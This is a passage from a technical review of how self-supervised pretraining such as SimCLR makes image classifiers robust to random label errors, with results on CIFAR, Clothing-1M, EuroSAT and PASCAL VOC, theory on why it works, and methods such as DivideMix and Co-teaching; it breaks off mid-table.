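The network trained from scratch took longer to reach its peak accuracy, then overfitted quickly and lost much of that accuracy. The pretrained network reached a higher peak and declined more slowly, but it also overfitted. Pretraining changes the initial weights, but the cross-entropy loss still falls with each wrong label the network fits, so someone using this approach would still have to decide when to stop training.

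The longer runs also help test whether the pretrained network did better only because it had more computing time. In the main experiment, 100 epochs of SimCLR took about 4 hours and the supervised stage took 10 minutes, so the pretrained network trained for about 25 times as long as the network trained from scratch. In the longer runs, the network trained from scratch still reached a lower peak, even though it had about two hours of supervised training and the pretrained network had about one hour of SimCLR. This is one dataset at one noise rate, but it makes unequal computing time an unlikely explanation for the whole gap. The relative difference in computing time is also smaller when there are many sets of labels to try, because the same pretrained encoder can be used for all of them.

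### A modest baseline

The longer runs reveal a weakness in the main comparison, which stops both networks after 10 epochs. If a network trained from scratch peaks later than a pretrained one, it may not have reached its best accuracy by then, which would exaggerate the benefit of pretraining.

Ordinary training can do better than this baseline. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* reports results for ResNet-34, a deeper network, trained from scratch for 100 epochs with plain cross-entropy. The network reached 92.9% on clean CIFAR-10 labels, almost ten points above the baseline of Szczecina and colleagues. On the human labels, it scored 87.8% with the majority vote, 77.7% with the worst labels and 55.5% on CIFAR-100N. The majority-vote and CIFAR-100N scores beat the pretrained ResNet-18 by 2.2 and 7.9 points.

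The two networks also trained on different versions of the images. SimCLR changes the images' colours, blurs them and turns some grey, while the supervised stage only crops and flips them. Part of the pretrained network's advantage may come from this extra variety rather than from learning without labels.

### Earlier experiments with in-domain pretraining

Two earlier papers compared networks whose accuracy on clean labels was nearly equal, which makes extra robustness easier to see.

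In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) pretrained a network on the CIFAR images for 100 epochs by having it predict how far each image had been rotated. They then trained it on the labels for 40 epochs while continuing the rotation task at half the weight of the ordinary loss. They did this with 0%, 10%, and so on up to 100% of the labels redrawn at random, and averaged the test error over the 11 settings. Pretraining lowered this average from 27.4% to 21.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.6% to 47.4% on CIFAR-100.

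With clean labels, the pretrained network did worse, by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on CIFAR-100. It did better at every noise level above 20%, so its advantage cannot have come from being a better classifier in general. But some of the advantage may have come from early stopping. Hendrycks and colleagues write that longer fine-tuning can remove the deficit on clean labels but also makes the network overfit wrong labels.

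Two years later, Ghosh and Lan, in *Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise*, tested SimCLR with far more training. They pretrained a ResNet-50 on the CIFAR images for 1,000 epochs and fine-tuned it for 120. They redrew labels from all the classes, including the correct one, so the true noise rates on CIFAR-10 are lower than the nominal ones. For comparison, they also started from a network trained on labeled ImageNet images shrunk to CIFAR's 32 × 32 pixels.

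| Nominal rate, CIFAR-10 | Labels really wrong | From scratch | After SimCLR | After labelled ImageNet at 32 × 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 95.1% | 94.6% | 96.5% |
| 20% | 18% | 86.8% | 93.3% | 92.4% |
| 50% | 45% | 79.4% | 92.0% | 91.6% |
| 80% | 72% | 62.9% | 88.8% | 83.3% |
| 90% | 81% | 42.7% | 82.9% | 62.7% |

With clean labels, the network pretrained with SimCLR was no more accurate than the one trained from scratch. With 72% of the labels wrong, it lost about 6 points of accuracy, compared with 32 for the network trained from scratch. On CIFAR-100 with a nominal noise rate of 80%, accuracy was 59.8% after SimCLR pretraining and 19.9% from scratch.

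The comparison is less tightly controlled than the one by Szczecina and colleagues. Ghosh and Lan took the from-scratch scores from an earlier paper, which used a smaller, 18-layer network. They also kept 1,000 clean examples for validation. Even so, a 26-point difference in accuracy lost is hard to attribute to the choice of network, since the two networks were almost equally accurate on clean labels.

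Ghosh and Lan also tested class-dependent noise between similar classes, which Szczecina and colleagues did not. With 40% noise, the SimCLR network scored 88.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 80.1% for a 34-layer network trained from scratch. On CIFAR-100, where some images in each class were given the label of a similar class, the scores were 54.3% and 42.7%. Pretraining can therefore help when mislabelled images tend to carry the label of a similar class, as they do when people make the errors. But these experiments did not test errors concentrated in groups of similar images.

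Pretraining did not replace noise-handling methods. At a nominal 80% label noise on CIFAR-10, DivideMix reached 93.2% accuracy without pretraining, 4.5 points above the SimCLR network trained with plain cross-entropy. At 90% noise, DivideMix scored 76.0%, below the SimCLR network. Meta-Weight Network uses a few clean labels to learn how much weight each training example should get. With 95% of the labels redrawn, it raised the SimCLR network's accuracy from 66.1% with plain cross-entropy to 87.2%, but scored only 18.5% when training started from random weights.

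### ImageNet weights and in-domain pretraining

In-domain pretraining also has to compete with the common practice of downloading an encoder trained on a large collection such as ImageNet.

Downloaded weights can by themselves give a large gain in robustness. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, pretrained a network on labelled ImageNet images at 32 × 32 pixels and fine-tuned it on noisy CIFAR labels. Compared with training from scratch, the test error averaged over 11 noise levels fell from 28.7% to 15.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.4% to 39.1% on CIFAR-100. Removing 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 gave an even lower error of 14.5%, so the gain did not depend on pretraining with those classes. However, the pretrained networks trained on the noisy labels for only 10 epochs, compared with 100 for the networks that started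 from scratch, so they also had less time to memorise the noise.

Szczecina and colleagues found that, with equal supervised training, ImageNet weights and SimCLR gave similar results on CIFAR-10 at noise rates up to 40%. The ImageNet weights were 0.8 points ahead with clean labels and at 20% noise, and SimCLR was 0.9 points ahead at 40%. SimCLR's lead grew to 3.5 points at 60% noise and 23.5 points at 80%, where the ImageNet network scored 33.7% and varied widely between runs. They conclude that ImageNet weights have little or no advantage over a random start when noise is high. Their results support this only at 80% noise, because at 60% the ImageNet network was still 14.5 points ahead of the one trained from scratch.

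Ordinary ImageNet photographs are much larger than CIFAR images, which could have put the downloaded weights at a disadvantage. Ghosh and Lan removed the size mismatch and found the same pattern under symmetric noise. Their ImageNet network was more accurate than the SimCLR one with clean labels, slightly less accurate at a nominal 20% noise, and 20 points behind at 90%. Under class-dependent noise at 40% on CIFAR-10, however, the ImageNet network was ahead by almost two points. Ghosh and Lan suggest this is because ImageNet and CIFAR share many classes. An encoder that has already learned from correct labels to separate cats from dogs may be less likely to confuse them after training on noisy labels.

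### Clothing photographs and satellite images

ImageNet pretraining should help less when ImageNet's classes have little in common with the task. Clothing-1M contains about a million photographs from shopping websites in 14 classes, only two of which appear in ImageNet. Its labels come from the text around each picture, and nearly 40% are wrong. Szczecina and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on these photographs with SimCLR, and 20 epochs were enough for it to outperform a network initialized with ImageNet weights after fine-tuning.

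Ghosh and Lan had found a similar advantage on this dataset, with 73.3% accuracy after SimCLR pretraining and 68.9% from ImageNet weights. However, they took the ImageNet figure from another paper, and the training procedures may have differed. The best noise-handling methods reached 74.8% from ImageNet weights, which puts SimCLR with plain cross-entropy 1.5 points behind them on real label errors from the web.

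For the EuroSAT satellite images, Szczecina and colleagues switched to a Vision Transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. They pretrained it on EuroSAT with each of seven methods for 100 epochs, then fine-tuned it for 10. They compared these models with one that started from random weights and one that started from downloaded DINOv2 weights.

| Starting point | Clean labels | 40% symmetric noise | Loss, in points |
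|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 90.02% | 83.19% | 6.8 |
| Downloaded DINOv2 weights | 96.78% | 92.94% | 3.8 |
| MAE on EuroSAT | 95.71% | 92.20% | 3.5 |
| DINOv2 method on EuroSAT | 96.11% | 94.15% | 2.0 |
| DINO on EuroSAT | 96.99% | 95.25% | 1.7 |
| MSN on EuroSAT | 97.58% | 96.22% | 1.4 |

The best result came from MSN, which hides part of one view of an image and trains the encoder to match its features to those of another view. All seven methods beat the random start by a wide margin. Five beat the downloaded weights at 40% noise, but only three did with clean labels. The two that still trailed those weights at 40% noise, MAE and a related method called SimMIM, learn by filling in missing pixels.

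The DINOv2 rows are the most informative because they show the same training method applied to different images. The downloaded weights were slightly better with clean labels, and in-domain pretraining was slightly better with noisy ones. Szczecina and colleagues write that they fine-tuned on EuroSAT's test set. They presumably meant the training set, since otherwise the scores would not measure accuracy on new images.

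### Segmentation with about 1,500 images

In-domain pretraining needs enough images to learn from. Szczecina and colleagues tested this on PASCAL VOC 2012, a semantic segmentation dataset with only about 1,500 training images. In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel. The researchers scored each class by dividing the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area the two regions cover, then averaged the scores over the classes.

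Pretraining with SimCLR on these images beat random initialization, but ImageNet weights did far better than either. The best results came from starting with ImageNet weights and continuing with SimCLR on the VOC images, for which ten epochs were enough.

The networks ranked similarly when the labels were noisy. The team relabelled whole regions of the training masks as a different class and recorded each network's peak score. SimCLR pretraining scored higher than a random start at every noise rate. Adding ten epochs of SimCLR to ImageNet weights also scored higher than ImageNet weights alone, and the gap was larger when at least half of the regions had wrong labels. Peak scores leave out any damage from memorisation later in training.

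For a small dataset, then, in-domain pretraining is more useful as an addition to downloaded weights than as a substitute. In-domain pretraining worked without downloaded weights on CIFAR-10, Clothing-1M and EuroSAT, which have far more images.

### Finding the wrong labels

A network that has learned the true classes should also be better at detecting mistakes in the labels. Szczecina and colleagues tested this with Confident Learning, the method behind the CleanLab software. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, start from a classifier's predicted probabilities and compute a threshold for each class j,

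t_j = the average probability of class j over all examples labelled j.

If an example labelled i has a probability of at least t_j for some other class j, it probably belongs to class j. When several classes pass their thresholds, the method picks the one with the highest probability. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 for "fox" and 0.8 for "dog". A picture labelled "fox", with a probability of 0.1 for "fox" and 0.85 for "dog", counts as a dog mislabelled as a fox. Each class has its own threshold because networks are often more confident about some classes than others, and a single threshold would assign too many examples to the classes with higher confidence.

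The method estimates how often one class is mislabeled as another by counting the examples for each pair of given and probable classes. The user can then remove the suspect examples and train again. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every label error exactly under certain conditions, including limits on the error in the predicted probabilities. They also assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, which is not true of human errors on CIFAR-10.

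The probabilities for each example should come from a network that did not train on it, because a network that has memorised a wrong label will give that label a high probability. Northcutt and colleagues therefore split the data into four parts and predict each part with a network trained on the other three. It is unclear whether Szczecina and colleagues followed this rule. They describe the network as predicting on a corrupted test set, but their results refer to errors in the training set.

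Balanced accuracy, one of the two reported scores, averages the share of wrong labels that the method flags and the share of correct labels that it does not flag, so random guessing gives 0.5 at any noise rate. On CIFAR-10, SimCLR pretraining raised balanced accuracy from 0.91 to 0.93 at a noise rate of 20%, from 0.79 to 0.88 at 60%, and from 0.61 to 0.73 at 80%.

The F1 score combines the share of flagged labels that are wrong with the share of wrong labels that the method flags. SimCLR pretraining raised it from 0.83 to 0.91 at 60% noise and from 0.73 to 0.76 at 80%. This score is misleading when most labels are wrong. At 80% noise, flagging every label would give an F1 score of 0.89, higher than either network achieved.

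Human errors again reduced the benefit. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.76 with the majority-vote labels of CIFAR-10N, from 0.81 to 0.84 with the worst labels, and from 0.70 to 0.71 on CIFAR-100N. Those datasets have human labels only for the training images, so the network had probably trained on the same wrong labels it then had to detect.

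## Why a classifier on pretrained features resists random errors

SimCLR pretraining made networks much more robust to random label errors but hardly more robust to errors made by human annotators. *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise* (Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) attributes the robustness to the way contrastive pretraining gives similar images almost the same features. A classifier trained on those features has to give similar images almost the same answer, so it cannot fit a wrong label on one cat without changing its answer for similar cats, most of which have correct labels. This does not help when similar images share the same wrong label.

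### The augmentation graph

Xue and colleagues use an augmentation graph, an idea they take from HaoChen and colleagues (2021), to describe the altered views of images that contrastive methods train on. Every possible view of every image is a point in the graph. The weight of the line between views i and j is

w_ij = E[A(i|x) · A(j|x)],

where x is an original image drawn at random and A(i|x) is the probability that altering x produces view i. Two views have a strong connection if the same photograph could easily produce both. A photograph that produces a view of a cat almost never produces a view of a truck as well, so the weight between those views is close to zero.

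A class can contain several sub-classes, such as apples and oranges in the class "fruit". The argument assumes that views from the same sub-class resemble each other, so their weights with any third view from that sub-class differ by a factor of at most 1 + δ. It also assumes that the sub-classes are distinct, so the weight between views from different sub-classes is at most ξ times the weight between any two views from the same one. Both δ and ξ have to be small.

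### Strong and weak patterns in the features

Take two views of cats and two of trucks, with equal weights inside each pair and none between the pairs. After scaling, so that each row adds up to one, the weights form this matrix:

| | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Truck 1 | Truck 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Truck 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

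Multiplying the matrix by the pattern (1, 1, 0, 0), which treats both cats alike, leaves the pattern unchanged, so its strength, or eigenvalue, is λ = 1. The same is true of (0, 0, 1, 1). Multiplying the matrix by (1, −1, 0, 0), which separates one cat from the other, gives only zeros, so that pattern has a strength of 0.

Contrastive pretraining transfers these patterns to the features. Let F be a matrix with a row for each view and a column for each feature. HaoChen and colleagues showed that minimising a contrastive loss similar to SimCLR's amounts to choosing F so that F·Fᵀ is as close as possible to the scaled weight matrix. F therefore contains the strongest patterns. Its singular values, which measure how much each pattern contributes to F, are the square roots of those patterns' strengths.

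Real views of cats are not interchangeable. If each cat in the example had a weight of 0.505 with itself and 0.495 with the other, the pattern that separates them would have a strength of 0.01 instead of 0. Xue and colleagues prove more generally that with K̄ sub-classes, F has K̄ strong patterns, and the strengths of all the others add up to order √δ + ξ. The true labels line up with the strong patterns because every image in a sub-class has the same true label, while fitting a wrong label on a single cat requires a weak pattern.

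### The bound for a linear head

In the analysis, the head is trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy, plus a penalty of strength β on large weights. The best head's predictions then have an exact formula: split the noisy labels into the patterns and multiply each one by λ/(λ + β), where λ is the pattern's strength. With β = 0.1, the head keeps 91% of a pattern with λ = 1 and 9% of one with λ = 0.01.

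Xue and colleagues first model label noise as random Gaussian amounts added to the label's numbers, with a total variance of σ² per image. The head's expected squared error on the training images, measured against their true labels, is then at most

[β/(1 + β)]² + O(δ + ξ) + σ²(K̄/n)/(1 + β)² + σ² · O((√δ + ξ)/β),

where n is the number of images and O(·) stands for an amount that shrinks at least in proportion to the bracket.

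| Term | Kind of error | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| [β/(1 + β)]² | Bias | The penalty shrinks even the correct predictions |
| O(δ + ξ) | Bias | The strong patterns do not match the true classes exactly |
| σ²(K̄/n)/(1 + β)² | Variance | Label noise gets through the strong patterns |
| σ² · O((√δ + ξ)/β) | Variance | Label noise gets through the weak patterns |

Suppose 50,000 images are split equally into ten sub-classes and β is 0.1. The head in effect averages the 5,000 labels in each sub-class, which leaves 1/5,000 of the noise variance, and dividing by 1.1² gives a noise term of 0.00017σ². With only 100 images, the head averages ten labels per sub-class and the term is 0.083σ², 500 times as large. The protection is therefore much weaker in small datasets. It also depends on having few strong patterns. If all the patterns in 512 features were equally strong, about 51 times as much noise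 would get through as with ten.

More of the noise may get through the weak patterns than through the strong ones. When views from different sub-classes have no connection (ξ = 0), the proof gives the main part of the weak-pattern term as σ²√(6K̄(p − K̄)δ)/(nβ), where p is the number of features. With 512 features, δ = 0.01 and 50,000 images, this is 0.0035σ², about 20 times the term for the strong patterns but still a tiny share of the noise. A larger β reduces both variance terms but increases the bias. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases the first bias term from 0.008 to 0.25.

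### Randomly flipped labels

Real errors replace one class with another. For this case, Xue and colleagues prove that the head predicts the true class of every training image, including the mislabelled ones, if ξ = 0 and the noise rate satisfies

η < 1/(1 + c · n_max/n_min) − O(√δ).

Here n_max and n_min are the sizes of the largest and smallest sub-classes, and c is the largest share of any sub-class's errors that go to a single wrong class. With equal sub-classes and δ = 0, the limit is 90% for symmetric noise with ten classes and 50% when all errors go to one class.

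These are the same as the flipping thresholds because, in this ideal case, the head predicts the most common label in each sub-class. It does so because its score for a class is the share of the sub-class's examples with that label, divided by 1 + β.

If the largest sub-class is five times the size of the smallest, the limit drops to 64% for symmetric noise and to 17% for errors that all go to one class. This part of the condition looks too strict. When the sub-classes are completely separate, the prediction for each depends only on its own labels, so the size of the others should make no difference.

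Overlap between sub-classes matters more when there are many of them. It can change the strengths of the patterns by up to order K̄^(5/2)·ξ, which for fixed ξ grows 316-fold between 10 and 100 sub-classes. Xue and colleagues found that a linear head on SimCLR features did worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 at the same noise rate, even though the ideal limit for symmetric noise is higher with 100 classes.

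### Why fine-tuning only delays memorisation

Full fine-tuning changes the features, but for a while the network still behaves roughly like a linear model in which the Jacobian, a matrix that records how each output changes with each weight, replaces F. With squared error, training fits a pattern at a speed proportional to the square of its singular value, so a pattern whose squared singular value is a hundredth of another's takes about 100 times as many steps to fit.

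Xue and colleagues computed the Jacobian of ResNet-32, a small 32-layer network, for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. After SimCLR pretraining, the smaller singular values were much lower than with random weights. They then trained both networks on labels with 80% symmetric noise. The loss on mislabelled images fell sharply within a few epochs for the network that started from random weights, and much more slowly for the pretrained one.

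However, pretraining hardly changed how well the strongest patterns matched the true labels. The ten strongest accounted for 10.1% of the true labels (by squared length) after pretraining and 10.0% with random weights, while giving every class the same score for every image would account for 10%. These measurements therefore support only part of the explanation for fine-tuned networks. Pretraining makes wrong labels slower to fit, but there is little sign that it makes the true classes easier to fit.

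The protection fades because the whole network can still memorise. Weak patterns still have some strength, and the Jacobian changes as the weights move, so the network can eventually separate individual images. Xue and colleagues compared frozen and trainable encoders on CIFAR and found that fine-tuning usually reached higher accuracy but overfitted if it ran long enough, especially at high noise rates.

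The delay gives noise-handling methods more time to work. Xue and colleagues combined SimCLR pretraining with early-learning regularisation (ELR), Mixup and Crust. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels, and Crust selects examples whose gradients cluster together. Each cell below gives accuracy without pretraining, then with it.

| Method, symmetric noise | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-100, 80% |
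|---|---|---|---|
| ELR | 90.6% / 91.3% | 69.5% / 77.7% | 23.4% / 35.9% |
| Mixup | 89.7% / 90.8% | 40.7% / 74.8% | 15.1% / 30.3% |
| Crust | 85.3% / 86.5% | 33.8% / 77.9% | 18.5% / 34.8% |
| Cross-entropy, pretrained only | 88.8% | 72.0% | 36.7% |

On CIFAR-10, pretraining added about one point of accuracy at 20% label noise and between 8 and 44 points at 80%. On CIFAR-100 at 80% noise, plain cross-entropy after pretraining did slightly better than any of the three combinations. On 66,000 web images with real label errors, pretraining raised ELR's accuracy from 76.3% to 79.5%.

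Fine-tuning a pretrained encoder on noisy labels can improve its features if the training method is designed to handle label noise. In *Contrastive Representations for Label Noise Require Fine-Tuning*, Nodet, Lemaire and colleagues (2021) tested six such methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found that fine-tuned SimCLR features outperformed frozen ones.

### When to freeze the encoder

Cheng and colleagues use their results on model capacity to work out when a frozen encoder should do better. They split a classifier's error into approximation error, which is the error of the best classifier a given design allows, and estimation error, which is the extra error from having to find that classifier with limited, noisy data. Freezing the encoder leaves fewer classifiers to choose from, which usually raises approximation error but lowers estimation error.

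In their bound, label noise affects only the estimation error. Under symmetric noise, N labelled examples count as

N · [1 − ηK/(K − 1)]²,

which for two classes is the square rule. CIFAR-10's 50,000 images count as about 15,400 at a noise rate of 40% and 617 at 80%.

Let A be the extra estimation error of a trainable encoder with clean labels, and B its advantage in approximation error. The frozen encoder has the lower bound on total error when

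A / [1 − ηK/(K − 1)] ≥ B.

With ten classes, if A is 2 percentage points and B is 4, freezing the encoder neither helps nor hurts accuracy at a noise rate of 45%. A better pretrained encoder loses less accuracy when frozen. If that lowers B to 2.5 points, freezing helps at noise rates above 18%.

Cheng and colleagues tested this by pretraining encoders with SimCLR for 1,000 epochs, then training on noisy labels for 100 epochs with the encoder either frozen or trainable. Judged by each run's peak accuracy, trainable encoders did better at low rates of symmetric noise and frozen ones at high rates. Frozen encoders overtook trainable ones at a lower noise rate on a set of dog and cat photographs, with about 12,500 images per class, than on CIFAR-100, which has 500. The researchers attribute the difference to encoder quality, because the dog and cat set gave the encoder more images per class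 to learn from.

With the frozen encoder, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only slightly as label noise increased, from 91.1% at 20% noise to 90.7% at 40%, 90.2% at 60% and 88.2% at 80%. An encoder pretrained with MoCo scored up to half a point higher at each rate.

Trainable encoders did better than frozen ones under class-dependent and instance-dependent noise. For these kinds of noise, the bound has an extra bias term that more data may not remove, so it no longer favours a frozen encoder at high noise rates. Balancing the labels helped with instance-dependent noise. For example, if 40% of 1,000 cats are labelled "dog" and 20% of 1,000 dogs are labelled "cat", there are 1,200 "dog" labels and 800 "cat" labels. Discarding a random third of the images labelled "dog" balances the counts and leaves noise rates of about 31% for cats and 27% for dogs, so the errors are spread more evenly between the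 classes.

The theory compares upper bounds, which can be far above the actual errors. With 50,000 clean labels and a model whose capacity is only 500 on the theorem's scale, the bound on estimation error is already above 100%. The theory can suggest whether noise favors freezing the encoder, but the noise rate at which to freeze it has to come from experiments.

Network size by itself also doesn't predict how well a classifier resists label noise. When Cheng and colleagues trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 80% noise, ResNet-18 reached 45.6% accuracy and the larger ResNet-50 only 38.7%. Xue and colleagues found that a larger network did better after SimCLR pretraining. At the same noise rate and with Mixup, replacing ResNet-32 with ResNet-34, which has 46 times as many weights, raised accuracy from 74.8% to 90.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.3% to 69.4% on CIFAR-100. They suggest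 that larger networks reach a lower contrastive loss, which brings their features closer to those in the theorem.

Some evidence from language models supports the capacity argument. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes earlier work in which methods that train only a small number of weights were generally more robust than full fine-tuning at noise rates of 20% to 60%. That work attributed the difference to these methods' limited capacity to memorise.

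### Tying the outputs to self-supervised features

Cheng and colleagues also propose a compromise between freezing and fine-tuning. The encoder stays trainable, but an extra loss term, or regulariser, ties the classifier's outputs to self-supervised features. A second head on the same encoder produces these features and trains at the same time with a contrastive loss.

For each pair of images in a batch, the regulariser compares the distance between their self-supervised features with the distance between their class outputs. It divides each distance by its average over the batch and penalises any mismatch. If a mislabelled cat image has nearly the same features as other cat images, predicting a different class for it raises the loss.

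The table shows peak and final accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks that started from random weights.

| Noise | Cross-entropy: peak / final | With the regulariser: peak / final |
|---|---|---|
| 60% symmetric | 61.3% / 32.8% | 69.0% / 65.1% |
| 80% symmetric | 38.5% / 15.1% | 61.9% / 56.8% |
| 40% class-dependent | 67.3% / 56.6% | 73.4% / 58.5% |

Under symmetric noise, the regulariser prevented most of the fall in accuracy after the peak. Adding the contrastive loss without the regulariser did not prevent overfitting. Under class-dependent noise, accuracy still fell by 15 points, and the final gain was only two points.

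The method reached 88.7% on the worst labels of CIFAR-10N, compared with 77.7% for plain cross-entropy, but it also started from a SimCLR encoder, so the regulariser accounts for only part of the gain. On Clothing-1M, where all three versions started from SimCLR, plain cross-entropy scored 70.9%, balancing the labels raised this to 73.0%, and adding the regulariser raised it to 73.5%.

A theorem for two equally common classes relates the regulariser's success to the quality of the features. It assumes that the network fits every correct label and that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud. The remaining error is

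η · [1/2 − 1/(2 + Δ)],

where Δ is eight times the variance within a class divided by the squared distance between the class centres. At a noise rate of 40%, the error is zero if each class is a single point, 10% if Δ is 2, and close to 20% if the classes overlap almost completely.

### Where the protection fails

The theorems by Xue and colleagues apply only to the training images. In their CIFAR experiments, a linear head's accuracy on the true training labels closely followed its test accuracy, especially at high noise rates, but they did not prove that this always happens. The theorems also assume features that minimise the contrastive loss exactly, which real training only approximates.

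A frozen encoder does not guarantee robustness to label noise when the dataset is small. *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports results for linear heads trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10, using frozen encoders pretrained on labelled ImageNet images. The three remedies tested were keeping only the directions in which the features vary most, projecting the features onto random directions, and tuning the penalty on large weights. The table shows results at 40% symmetric noise for heads trained on 4,000 images, with another 1,000 clean images held back to choose the settings. The clean-label results use all 5,000 images.

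| Frozen encoder | Clean labels | Default head | Strongest directions only | All directions, tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.6% | 61.4% | 75.9% | 78.6% |
| VGG-16 | 80.7% | 58.2% | 71.7% | 75.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.8% | 50.2% | 84.1% | 85.9% |

The 40 strongest directions contained at least 98.5% of the measured separation between classes. The default heads had therefore used many of the remaining directions mainly to fit wrong labels, as the singular-value account predicts. Keeping random directions instead gave only about 40% to 75% of the improvement, so having fewer features explains only part of the gain. Tuning the penalty, which plays the same role as β, worked best in every case. On CIFAR-100, dropping the weaker directions gained only 1.7 points at 40% noise. These encoders were trained on labels, so the experiment tests the account of the head but not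 the claim that contrastive pretraining produces suitable features.

The theory also requires the features to separate the classes. In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) trained a linear probe on frozen DINOv2 features of skin-lesion images, where some classes overlap. Symmetric label noise of 40% cut the probe's mean per-class accuracy from 62.2% to 40.9%.

Errors that depend on the features may be concentrated in a few sub-classes, which may leave those sub-classes without the minimum number of correct labels that the proof for flipped labels requires. Suppose 1,000 deer form ten equal sub-classes, and 60 of the 100 deer in one sub-class are labeled "horse". The noise rate for deer is 6%, far below the 50% limit, but the head predicts the majority label in each sub-class, so it classifies all 100 of those deer as horses. Its error rate on deer is 10%, higher than the 6% error rate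 of the labels.

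## Label-free pretraining combined with methods that handle noise

Label-free pretraining slows memorisation but does not identify the wrong labels. Noise-handling methods search for them, but many first train on all the labels, which can damage the network before the search starts. In 2022, Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues, in *Contrast to Divide*, combined the two by pretraining a network on the training images and then applying an existing noise-handling method. On CIFAR-100 with 90% of the labels redrawn at random, this raised the final accuracy of one such method, DivideMix, from 31.0% to 58.5%, with most of the gain coming from pretraining alone.

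### Co-teaching

Networks fit correct labels sooner than wrong ones, so a high loss early in training suggests that a label is wrong. Co-teaching uses this to train two networks side by side. For each small batch of images:

1. Each network computes its loss on every image.
2. Each network keeps the images with the lowest losses and discards a share equal to the estimated noise rate.
3. Each network updates its weights using the images that the other one kept.

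A network that chose its own training images could reinforce its own mistakes. Two networks make partly different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the other's.

Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* that the noise rate varies from batch to batch. With 40% of labels wrong, a batch of 128 images has 51 wrong labels on average but could easily have 45 or 57. Always discarding 51 images therefore removes correct labels from some batches and leaves wrong ones in others. In their tests on CIFAR-100 with a seven-layer network, Co-teaching raised accuracy from 17.0% to 35.0% at a nominal symmetric noise rate of 50%, but only from 27.3% to 28.4% with 40% class-dependent noise.

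### DivideMix and ELR+

DivideMix judges each image separately and makes use of the images it suspects. It also trains two networks, starting with a warm-up on all the noisy labels that lasts 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *XMix*, describe the steps that follow in each epoch:

1. A network computes its loss on every training image.
2. The program fits two overlapping bell curves, called a Gaussian mixture, to these losses. The curve with the lower average represents the correct labels.
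3. For each image, the program calculates the probability that the label is correct, w = π₁N₁(ℓ) / [π₁N₁(ℓ) + π₂N₂(ℓ)]. Here ℓ is the image's loss, N₁ and N₂ are the heights of the two curves at that loss, and π₁ and π₂ are the shares of images that belong to each curve.
4. Images with w above a threshold, normally 0.5, keep their labels. The rest count as unlabelled and receive pseudo-labels based on predictions for several altered views.
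5. The other network trains on both groups using MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that blends pairs of images and their labels.

Suppose each curve accounts for half the images, and losses average 0.2 for correct labels (standard deviation 0.1) and 0.8 for wrong labels (standard deviation 0.2). An image with a loss of 0.4 then has a 67% chance of being correctly labelled, so DivideMix keeps its label. At a loss of 0.5 the chance falls to 6%, and DivideMix discards the label.

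ELR+ relies on the early-learning regularisation term, which rewards a network for making predictions that are consistent with its earlier ones, instead of sorting the images into groups. It increases the weight of that term gradually, so training starts out close to ordinary supervised training, which serves as a warm-up here too.

### The warm-up problem

By the end of the warm-up, a network needs useful features and a clear gap between its losses on correct and wrong labels. Zheltonozhskii and colleagues measured both after every epoch on CIFAR-100, at nominal noise rates of 50% and 90%. They judged the features by training a linear classifier on them with clean labels, and the gap by checking how well a Gaussian mixture separated correct labels from wrong ones.

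Both measures peaked at about the same epoch and then fell. More noise lowered them and made them fall faster. When noise is heavy, even stopping the warm-up at its best epoch would leave poor features and poor separation.

The effect on DivideMix shows in the labels it keeps. The table uses Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 measurements, and the share of correct labels is calculated for redrawn labels.

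| Nominal noise rate | Correct labels in the training set | Correct labels among those kept | Share of all correct labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 99.3% | 84.5% |
| 50% | 55% | 94.9% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 28% | 80.3% | 52.7% |
| 90% | 19% | 38.6% | 77.0% |

At a nominal 90% noise rate, DivideMix selects about 19,000 labels as clean, but more than 60% of them are wrong. It then trains on these labels and uses the resulting network to choose the next set. The selection also becomes less even across classes, so some have very few selected images.

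### Pretraining before the warm-up

In Contrast to Divide, Zheltonozhskii and colleagues pretrained networks with SimCLR on the CIFAR images for 1,000 epochs, then ran DivideMix or ELR+ from those weights. After one epoch of warm-up, the features and the separation of losses were both better than their best without pretraining. Five epochs of warm-up were enough at every noise rate. The pretrained network identified most wrong labels with high confidence, so the team could also lower DivideMix's threshold from 0.5 to 0.03 and discard a label only if its chance of being correct was below 3%.

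They also fine-tuned SimCLR networks using only cross-entropy and mixup, which shows how much of the improvement remains without DivideMix or ELR+. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-100, except that the ELR+ scores come from the epoch with the best validation score.

| Noise, CIFAR-100 | DivideMix | SimCLR, then DivideMix | ELR+ | SimCLR, then ELR+ | SimCLR, then cross-entropy with mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
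| 20% symmetric | 76.9% | 78.3% | 77.6% | 79.0% | 76.3% |
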